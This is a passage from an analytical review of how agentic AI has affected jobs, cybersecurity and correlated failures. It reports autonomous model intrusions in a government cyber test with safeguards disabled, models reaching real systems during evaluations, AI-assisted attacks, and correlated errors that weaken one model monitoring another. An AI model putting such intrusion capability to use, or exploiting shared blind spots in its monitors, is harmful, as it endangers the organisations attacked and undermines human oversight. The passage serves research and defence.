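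If firms in general were rushing to adopt agents, adoption would probably have grown faster than this. A race among software firms would fit the figures better, but so would the simpler explanation that AI is more useful for writing code than for most other work. Three quarters of establishments were not using AI at all, although many of them must have had competitors that were. But adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, so some had adopted AI sooner than they planned.

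Speed is also a poor measure of a race, because a firm can adopt agents quickly and still vet them well, or vet them badly despite moving slowly. Better evidence would show that firms check less because they fear their rivals, and that they would slow down if the others did too. The best evidence of such fear is still anecdotal. Nolan attributes part of the problem to "C-Suite FOMO", senior executives' fear of missing out on the productivity gains that AI laboratories claim. An unnamed Amazon engineer told her that people were relying on AI so much that they had essentially stopped reviewing code. Neither observation shows that executives would have preferred a slower pace. If they overestimate the agents, better information might be enough to change their behavior, whereas in a true race even a well-informed firm would skip the checks.

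The evidence supports the 2023 argument's claims about the flaws better than its claims about their cause. Agents write code whose defects are easy to miss, and companies release some of it without understanding it. Competition may well be part of the reason in software, but none of these studies compared how carefully a firm vetted its agents before and after a rival adopted them.

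## Do agents displace workers, and who gains from them first?

Conventional software automates work that someone can describe step by step in advance. Shavit and colleagues argue that agents widen the range of work that is routine enough to automate, because they can adapt to unexpected conditions, gather context and adjust to a user's preferences. For example, a conventional program can pay a supplier's invoice if it matches the order, but if the supplier delivered only half the goods, a clerk has to sort it out. An agent could read the delivery note, ask the warehouse what arrived, and hold the payment for a manager who likes to approve partial payments in person.

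Shavit and colleagues claim only that agents increase the range of tasks AI can do, and that AI could then help clerks or replace them. They think this might raise productivity and growth, but also displace many workers. Some would lose jobs that agents could do entirely, and others would have less job security because agents had made their skills less rare. Shavit and colleagues also expect some people and firms to benefit sooner than others, which they call differential adoption.

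### Measuring which jobs are exposed

Shavit and colleagues compare the effect of agents with that of giving a model tools, citing *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin worked on both that study and the white paper. *GPTs are GPTs* estimated how much American work large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could speed up. Human raters and the model GPT-4 separately judged 19,265 tasks from a database covering 1,016 occupations.

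Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. Exposure is direct if a language model could do this alone. Other exposed tasks would also need additional software built on the model. If a job consists of ten equally important tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four would need the extra software, its exposure is 20% counting only the first kind and 60% counting both. Eloundou and colleagues mostly use a measure that gives the second kind half weight, which puts this job's exposure at 40%.

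"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of all tasks, and that additional software would raise this to between 47% and 56%. By the middle of its three measures of exposure, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The increase from additional software supports the claim about agents, since an agent is largely a language model with such software added. However, the raters were judging software that people could build, much of which did not yet exist.

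Exposure describes what is technically possible. A task gets the same score whether AI would help a worker do it faster or replace the worker, and Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when firms would adopt the technology. The ratings are also rough. The raters knew language models well but often knew little about the occupations, and barbers were rated fairly exposed because the method did not weight tasks by their importance to the job.

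### From exposed tasks to jobs

Even when agents replace human work, employment depends on how much more of the product customers buy. Suppose agents take over 30% of the hours a firm needs per unit of output, so that work which used to take 100 human hours now takes 70. If demand rises by 20%, the firm needs 84 hours (70 × 1.2), and employment falls by 16%. If demand rises by 50%, it needs 105 hours, and employment rises by 5%. Employment stays the same if demand rises by about 43%.

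That is a lot to expect from lower prices alone. If wages make up half of the firm's costs, the agents cost nothing to run, and the firm passes on the whole saving, its price falls 15%. Customers would then have to buy 43% more in response to a 15% price cut. This might happen with custom software, which many small businesses would like but cannot afford. It is harder to imagine with payroll processing, because a company does not need to pay its staff more often when processing gets cheaper.

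A firm's total headcount can also hide a change in who does the work. If agents take over the tasks of junior staff, a firm whose demand rises by 50% might employ more people overall but hire fewer beginners.

### Fewer openings for young workers

US payroll data show something like this. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using GPT-4's ratings from Eloundou and colleagues.

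Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

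The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports a similar pattern in unemployment. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people take longer to find new jobs, not because more of them lose their jobs. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, mentions similar effects on hiring in Britain.

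Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use AI in each occupation, using data from the Anthropic Economic Index. The index classifies conversations with Claude by whether the AI does the task for the user or helps the user do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly did the task, while employment was flat or rising where it mostly helped, especially among experienced workers. People use agents to hand over whole tasks, so these results are probably the best available clue to how agents affect jobs.

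But agents cannot have caused most of the gap. It began to open in 2023 and had reached 15% by July 2025, before the recent surge in coding agent use. Chatbots or something other than AI must have caused much of the early decline.

Education may explain part of the fall in young workers' employment. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 18 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of workers with a college degree, the difference shrank to 9 points. When they also adjusted for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Employers may have lost interest in young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may replace young graduates in particular, because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. In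 that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the adjustment is meant to isolate.

There are other reasons for caution. Exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The ADP sample has few very small firms, and the gap is less pronounced in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

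### Studies that find little effect

New graduates should be among the first affected if AI is closing off entry-level work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines US survey data for June, July and August 2026, the months when most graduates start looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates was no higher than its usual summer peak, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but are not actively looking. Including them makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but that broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

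*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, is less reassuring. Among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. The two results are partly compatible. Fairlie and Wu's main results cover graduates as a whole, so declines in a few majors might not show up in them, and computer science graduates who take jobs in shops do not count as unemployed.

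The most serious challenge to blaming AI comes from a Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). It surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, office clerical work and software development. Two years after ChatGPT's release, using chatbots had no detectable effect on workers' pay or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

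Humlum and Vestergaard also found fewer early-career workers in exposed occupations, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut back on these workers any more than other workplaces had. If chatbots were replacing early-career workers, the decline should have been steeper where people used chatbots most.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to several problems with comparing adopters and non-adopters. A firm that does well with AI may take business from a rival that doesn't use it, so the jobs disappear at the rival. Firms may also hire less now because they expect AI to do the work later. Both would hide an effect from the Danish comparison, although neither is easy to demonstrate. The Danish data also end in December 2024 and cover chatbots, so they cannot show what agents have done since.

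Studies of the whole labor market have found little effect from AI so far. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, reported for Brookings, a think tank, that the mix of occupations had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's October 14, 2026 analysis again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

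### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), which is hard to reconcile with mass displacement. But the figure is not entirely healthy, because employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and the rate fell as the workforce shrank by about 178,000. The rate can also be low while beginners, who are a small part of the workforce, have poor prospects.

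Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists have counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is an average of about 5,000 a month. The count includes only announced layoffs, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The payroll data suggest that AI affects jobs mainly by reducing hiring, so the count probably misses most of the effect. As of June 2026, Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

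The count of job cuts attributed to AI can also be too high. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who argues that AI has been a convenient scapegoat for companies that wanted to shrink anyway. Other companies may be cutting staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm tracks announced job cuts, has suggested that the money for some roles is going to AI, whether or not AI does the work. A company that lays off recruiters to pay for data centers can truthfully give AI as the reason, even though no agent has replaced them.

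Challenger's monthly figures are another reason not to rely on such attributions. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so the figures may depend more on when a few large companies announce cuts and how they explain them than on how much work AI takes over.

Goldman nevertheless finds weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August, the bank described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). By late October, a Goldman memo listed finance, telecommunications and administrative services among the industries affected.

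### Who can make use of agents?

Shavit and colleagues expected that even people in similar positions would differ in how well they could use agents, depending on which abilities became reliable first. They also worried about people without digital skills or access to technology. The Danish survey suggests that use also depends heavily on the employer. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them at work and 7% used them daily. Where employers encouraged their use, supplied their own chatbot and offered training, the shares were 93% and 28%. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported that such investments also narrowed the gaps in use between demographic groups.

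A few workers have gained substantially. Danish chatbot users were more likely than others to change occupation, most often into IT support or clerical work, which require no formal credentials. Those who switched tended to enter better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. This fits the white paper's suggestion that AI could help people move into new jobs by making rare expertise easier to obtain. But people often change jobs for better pay, so chatbots may account for only part of the faster growth.

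According to the white paper, agents could favor either small or large firms. A small firm could use them to get expertise it could never afford to hire, such as a lawyer's or a data analyst's. A large firm can pay to run more agents and may have its own data to train them on. So far, adoption favors large firms. More than half of US establishments with over 250 employees expect to be using AI within six months, while growth in adoption has slowed among the smallest. But adoption figures don't measure how much a firm gains, and a ten-person company could gain more from one good bookkeeping agent than a bank gains from hundreds. In Denmark, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not grown faster than others by the end of 2024.

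There is even less evidence on which countries gain first. Danes use AI chatbots about as much as Americans do, but Denmark, Britain and the United States are all rich countries with good internet access. Shavit and colleagues hoped that agents might reduce gaps in access to technology, as smartphones did by bringing the internet to underserved populations, but studies of rich countries cannot test this.

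### How the predictions have fared

The claim that agents would expand the range of tasks considered routine has held up well. In 2023, building working software from a short description required a programmer. Agents now do it regularly, though the software is often insecure.

The large-scale displacement that Shavit and colleagues considered possible has not happened. The effect in the payroll data is narrower and seems to fall mostly on people who were never hired. Shavit and colleagues wrote only about workers whose jobs agents would automate or make less secure. The drop in hiring may also hurt employers later, because those who train few beginners now will have fewer experienced staff.

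Studies disagree on whether AI has weakened the position of people who keep their jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations for the investment firm Apollo. It found that real wage growth declined by 6.7% in occupations with heavy AI use after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was larger for low earners, with no significant change for top earners. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment adjusted while base pay hardly changed, and the Danish study found no effect on pay or hours. It is too early to say which is right, or whether small or large firms will gain more.

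Workers who do lose their jobs may have a harder time than the low unemployment rate suggests. Goldman finds that those aged 35 and older are hit hardest, and their job searches take about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Most of the research focuses on young workers, which could be misleading because experienced workers may rarely lose their jobs to AI but suffer more when they do.

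Some of the displacement may also be delayed. Goldman expects AI to displace about one in 11 workers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. Its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers replaced by automation. If they do so again, agents could take over a good deal of work during an expansion without causing many layoffs until the next recession.

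## Do agents help attackers more than defenders?

Agents automate some tasks more easily than others. This affects which workers' jobs change first, and it can also affect whether attackers or defenders win. Shavit and colleagues argue that society keeps many harms in check through rough balances between attackers and defenders, and that uneven automation is likely to upset some of these balances, for example in cybersecurity.

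### When alerts outnumber analysts

Cyberdefense still depends on people who monitor networks and respond to attacks. Shavit and colleagues point out that this is feasible because attackers are also people, so they can launch only so many attacks. If agents took over much of the attackers' work while monitoring stayed hard to automate, attacks could multiply and defense would weaken. If agents instead made monitoring and response cheaper than producing new attacks, defense would get easier. Shavit and colleagues think the net effect is very difficult to predict.

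Suppose a bank has 20 security analysts who can each check 50 alerts a day, or 1,000 together. On a normal day there are 800 alerts, so the team can check every one. Then attackers start using agents, and the number rises to 8,000. The bank would need 160 analysts to check them all. With 20, it needs software to clear the other 7,000, or 87.5%, without human review.

The software also has to clear the right alerts. If 1% of alerts are real attacks, the analysts used to see all eight of them each day. Now there are 80, and software that wrongly dismisses 5% of them lets through four a day that no one has checked. But if the software cleared exactly the 7,920 false alarms, two analysts could check the remaining 80, and the bank could defend itself with a smaller team than before despite facing ten times as many attacks.

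In a footnote, Shavit and colleagues add that agents are themselves new targets. If the bank uses an agent to sort its alerts, it has to protect that agent as well. Companies that use agents for other work, such as answering customers, also give attackers more targets.

### What counts as an advantage

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. If a technology helps defenders more than attackers, both sides have less reason to attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that an invading army is traditionally said to need three times as many soldiers as the defending one. In cybersecurity, many people believe attackers have the advantage, but there is no consensus.

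The balance between attackers and defenders is hard to assess partly because it can refer to how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how much influence a state gains by threatening them, or how much inconvenience defense causes, such as having to remember many passwords. One measure can improve while another worsens. For example, a bank might lose less money to criminals but still be worse off because it spends so much more on security. Spending is also hard to compare, since estimates of the cost of an offensive operation vary by a factor of about a million.

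Lohn therefore asks how AI will shift the balance, whichever side is ahead now. He collects nine arguments for an advantage to attackers and nine for an advantage to defenders. Attackers need to succeed only once, and they choose whom to strike and when. Defenders must keep their systems reliable and often face more bureaucracy. But defenders also decide how their networks are laid out, can observe activity on them, and outnumber attackers. They benefit, too, from the time an attack takes. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer because AI would strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged, though he describes his assessments as preliminary.

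Agents probably weaken one of defenders' advantages, which is time. Suppose a software company publishes a fix for a flaw, and a hospital takes 15 days to install it. If attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the hospital is safe. If agents cut that to two days, the hospital is exposed for 13 days. Agents might also help the hospital install fixes faster, but it would have to install them within two days to stay safe.

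The answer also depends on who is defending. Large banks and technology firms can pay for teams that work around the clock, but smaller organizations cannot. A tool that helps well-staffed defenders keep up may therefore do little for a local clinic.

### Why defense may be harder to automate

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. His September 2026 blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political.

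Attackers can usually tell whether they have succeeded, and automated tools work well when success is clear. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) explains, in its account of Chismon's post, that defenders often cannot tell. Mistakes also do defenders more harm. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon thinks a person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He adds that some board members would see little difference between a successful attack and a botched defense, except that they could confront only the defender.

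This adds to the 2023 argument, which emphasized the number of attacks people have to monitor. Even if software sorted the bank's alerts perfectly, the bank could still be slow to act on them. The FBI's December 2026 advice suggests that waiting for a person is sometimes too slow. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bureau wants organizations to contain AI attacks automatically but keep human approval for payments.

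The two positions are easier to reconcile if some defensive actions are safer to automate than others. Chismon suggests judging an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these criteria, an agent might lock one employee's account for an hour without asking, but not disconnect a hospital's whole network. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat intelligence for human analysts. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which agents are meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. However, Chismon says making autonomous defense safe enough is still an unsolved problem.

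### Giving defenders a head start

Shavit and colleagues recommend differential technological development, citing a 2022 paper by Jonas Sandbrink and others. Its premise is that some technologies reduce the risks of others or can safely replace them, as low-emission energy can replace fossil fuels. Governments and other funders can therefore reduce risk by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. In cybersecurity, they could pay for better monitoring software before attack agents become common. A developer could also hold back a model until software companies have fixed the flaws it can find.

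Attackers and defenders often want the same technology, since an agent that finds flaws can help a company fix them or a criminal exploit them. Developers can still control who gets it first. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model with fewer restrictions on security work, for defenders it had vetted. Many defenders had found that leading models refused their requests. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its more capable Astra model, saying it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

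This kind of head start may be short. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. Internal tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research organization, found that in 2025 such models were six to ten months behind the leading models in hacking ability. The institute later found a smaller gap, but could not say whether open-weight models would match the most recent jump by leading ones. Defenders who need a year to replace old systems would gain little from a lead of a few months.

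### What models can do in a test

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reported on attempts by three OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, without human help. The network had passed a security design review, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. Both Astra models succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

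Progress had been fast. Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older 32-step network test from the AI Security Institute, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute had built in the vulnerabilities that led from each step to the next.

The institute also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and newer models have since done better than projected, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

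But the Zero Energy test made things easier for the models in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of what a customer could do with the public version. A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. No security team was watching the network, whereas in a real company someone might have noticed the intrusion and shut it down within those five hours.

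The test also measured only how agents perform as attackers. To learn whether agents help attackers more than defenders, the institute would need to have capable agents run the defense too, and compare the results with those of human attackers against human defenders. The NCSC still took the result seriously and said that organizations must reassess their resilience now.

Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means, as Martin reported in September. These incidents are better evidence than any simulation that the ability carries over to real networks, though the targets may have been poorly protected.

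### More attacks in late 2026

For much of 2026, officials warned about AI-driven attacks that had not yet arrived in large numbers. In September, attacks had still not risen to match the record number of patches. On November 3, NCSC head Richard Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the flaws companies were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*).

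Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements could both be true. The agency may have needed several weeks to recognize the change, or attackers who used to work by hand may have switched to agents, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than attacks as a whole.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a similar warning issued on December 5, describes a shift toward largely automated attacks, with campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration requires for AI.) Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the victims or the people responsible. The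 US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Without a count from earlier years, it is hard to know how large the increase is.

According to the NCSC, these attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker would have lacked. Standard good practice would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attacks are also noisy and so easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier.

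This evidence fits the 2023 argument fairly well, because that argument was about the volume of attacks and didn't depend on agents inventing new ones. The NCSC says agents work faster than unaided human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They can find in minutes a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years. This makes it less realistic for an organization with poor security to hope that nobody will bother to look for its weaknesses, but it has probably hurt careful organizations much less.

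Many organizations have neglected good security practice for years, often because they lack staff or depend on old equipment. If they continue to neglect it, attackers will gain from agents even though defenders could in principle have stopped the attacks.

### Flaws that defenders find first

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and fix them. Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received fixes for more than a thousand in a month. A single fix can protect everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each target separately. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes other defensive uses, including better threat detection.

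It is hard to tell from the number of fixes whether software is getting safer. If companies are working through a limited number of old flaws, each fix leaves fewer for attackers. But agents also write a lot of insecure code, which adds new flaws. And a fix helps only the organizations that install it, and some may hesitate because hurried patching can cause outages.

Cryptography may take much longer to repair. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics.

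The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. This is close to differential technological development, since the replacement already exists and secrecy gives people time to adopt it. But the companies note that laboratories outside the US also do such research, so someone else could find the same weaknesses before the move is complete.

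Changing cryptography also takes far more work than installing a patch, because many programs and devices have to change together. A change cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, if the weaknesses affect them. The statement does not specify which algorithms are involved, so outsiders cannot judge how much harm the weaknesses could cause.

### A temporary advantage or a lasting one?

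The Zero Energy test shows that a model can break into a network nobody is defending, and the official warnings show that attackers have begun to use agents. A lasting change in the balance between attackers and defenders would mean that defenders were still worse off after they had time to adapt.

A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, predicts that AI will expose some organizations before they can respond, but that defenders will then adapt by using the same tools. In the 2000s, people had similar worries about new tools that automated parts of hacking. Attackers did use those tools, but serious defenders also used them to test their own systems, and human skill still mattered.

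Chismon's argument is a reason to doubt this comparison. Attackers and defenders both needed skilled people to use the older tools, whereas agents can do much of the work themselves, and attackers can let them do it with less risk. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told Computer Weekly that cyberspace has seen a good deal of harm but no catastrophe, partly because people could normally use advanced code for good as well as for harm. He thinks AI puts that balance in question, and he worries most about powerful tools becoming available to new attackers.

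If the RUSI commentary is right, successful attacks should rise for a while and then fall as organizations fix their old weaknesses. If the change is lasting, losses should stay high even among organizations that patch promptly, or those organizations should have to keep spending more to hold losses steady. An increase that began in September 2026 is consistent with both possibilities.

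## Can many agents fail at once?

A weakness in widely used cryptography endangers many organizations at once because they all rely on the same mathematics. Organizations could come to depend on agents in a similar way. Shavit and colleagues list correlated failures as their fourth indirect impact and think these failures could be more dangerous with agents than with other AI systems, because people may give agents more power.

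Many agents may fail at once because developers often use similar data and methods to train their models, which can give the models the same weaknesses. A malicious prompt that corrupts one model can also corrupt others, and a bias in shared training data could lead agents everywhere to leave the same news article out of their recommendations. A power or internet outage also stops every agent that relies on the affected infrastructure. Agents can also pass errors to one another because they read what other agents have written and may exchange messages directly.

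A precaution against one of these causes may not protect against another. If two banks run different models on the same cloud service, an outage there stops both. If they run the same model on different cloud services, one bank can keep working during the other's outage, but their agents may wrongly reject the same creditworthy borrower.

### A day when every chatbot fails

Shavit and colleagues give the example of a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time and which has a few employees to handle those cases. Suppose the company receives 10,000 applications a day. If the failures are independent, there will be about 100 a day, with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). If the company has enough staff to handle 130 cases a day, three standard deviations above the average, they can cope on nearly every day.

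Now suppose the chatbot works perfectly on 99 days out of 100 and fails on every application on the other day. The average is still 100 failures a day, but on the bad day the same staff can handle only 1.3% of the applications. They would need about 77 days to clear the backlog.

The company may not anticipate this. If each day has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of no bad day in the first 60 days is 0.99^60, or about 55%. If bad days came only once in 1,000 days, the company would have a 69% chance of getting through a whole year without one. Until the first bad day, its records would show employees with nothing to do, which would give it little reason to keep them. Testing may not reveal the problem either, because a correlated failure depends on the agents' changing surroundings as well as the agents themselves.

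The calculation also assumes that the staff still know how to assess a loan. Shavit and colleagues suggest that if agents entirely replace people in some tasks, human expertise may fade until people depend on the agents completely. They offer no evidence for this, but it is plausible for work that people learn by doing, especially if companies hire fewer beginners.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

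Wide reliance on the same or similar models, data or methods is called algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a monoculture can do harm even without the equivalent of a disease. In their model, two firms rank the same pool of candidates. Each can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire one person each, in random order, choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available.

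If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would get a new ranking, which might put someone else first. For the same reason, a committee with two posts to fill may do better to hire its first choice and then rank the remaining candidates again the next day.

The theorem assumes that the firm hiring second does better with an independent ranking than with a shared one of equal accuracy, and that it also does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the human evaluators, that each firm would choose whatever the other did. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it. The game about vetting code has the same problem. In hiring, the problem disappears if the algorithm is nearly perfect, because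 the firms would then hire the two best candidates.

The losses may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much welfare a hiring market of this general kind can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to the market's overall welfare. However, every firm can still reject the same applicant even when the market does well overall.

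*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies this second problem. It divides the share of people for whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two systems each fail for 10% of people and the failures are independent, both would fail for 1%. If both actually fail for 3%, the ratio is 3.

In the experiments, models trained on exactly the same data generally had a higher ratio than models trained on separate samples from the same source. The two groups had nearly identical error rates, so a company that checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

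The results were mixed when systems shared a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks. Image classifiers built on a shared foundation model had a lower ratio than classifiers trained from scratch, which surprised the researchers. Among the systems that shared a model, the ratio was highest when the researchers left the model unchanged and only added a simple classifier. That setup may be the closest to how some companies build agents, by writing instructions for an existing model, though the experiments used much smaller models from before ChatGPT.

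### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A company could try to avoid these problems by using a different model than its rivals use, or by having a second model check the first. Either approach works only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

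Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a weak applicant should do badly at most firms.

Adding more models to a panel helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The panel was therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, by the standard formula 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391). All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer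 than one expected if their errors had been independent.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote did not always produce the right answer.

Comparing models two at a time can also hide the risk that all of them fail together. Suppose three models each get 50 of 100 questions wrong, and any two of them fail on 25 of the same questions. All three might fail on the same 25 questions, with each failing alone on another 25. Or each pair might fail together on a different set of 25, and all three never fail on the same question. Comparing pairs gives the same results in both cases.

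In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proved this point in general and tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the rate Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems.

For a deployer who uses one model to monitor another, choosing accurate models may matter more than choosing models from different developers. If each model accepts a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share that both accept is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20% and *r* at 0.36, this is 9.8%. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while halving *p* to 10% and keeping *r* at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

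*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a similar pattern in 15 models, using judgments read from the models' internal activity. By one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly. Better models could also have more similar errors and still fail together less often, because they make fewer errors in total.

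### Shared mistakes or hard questions?

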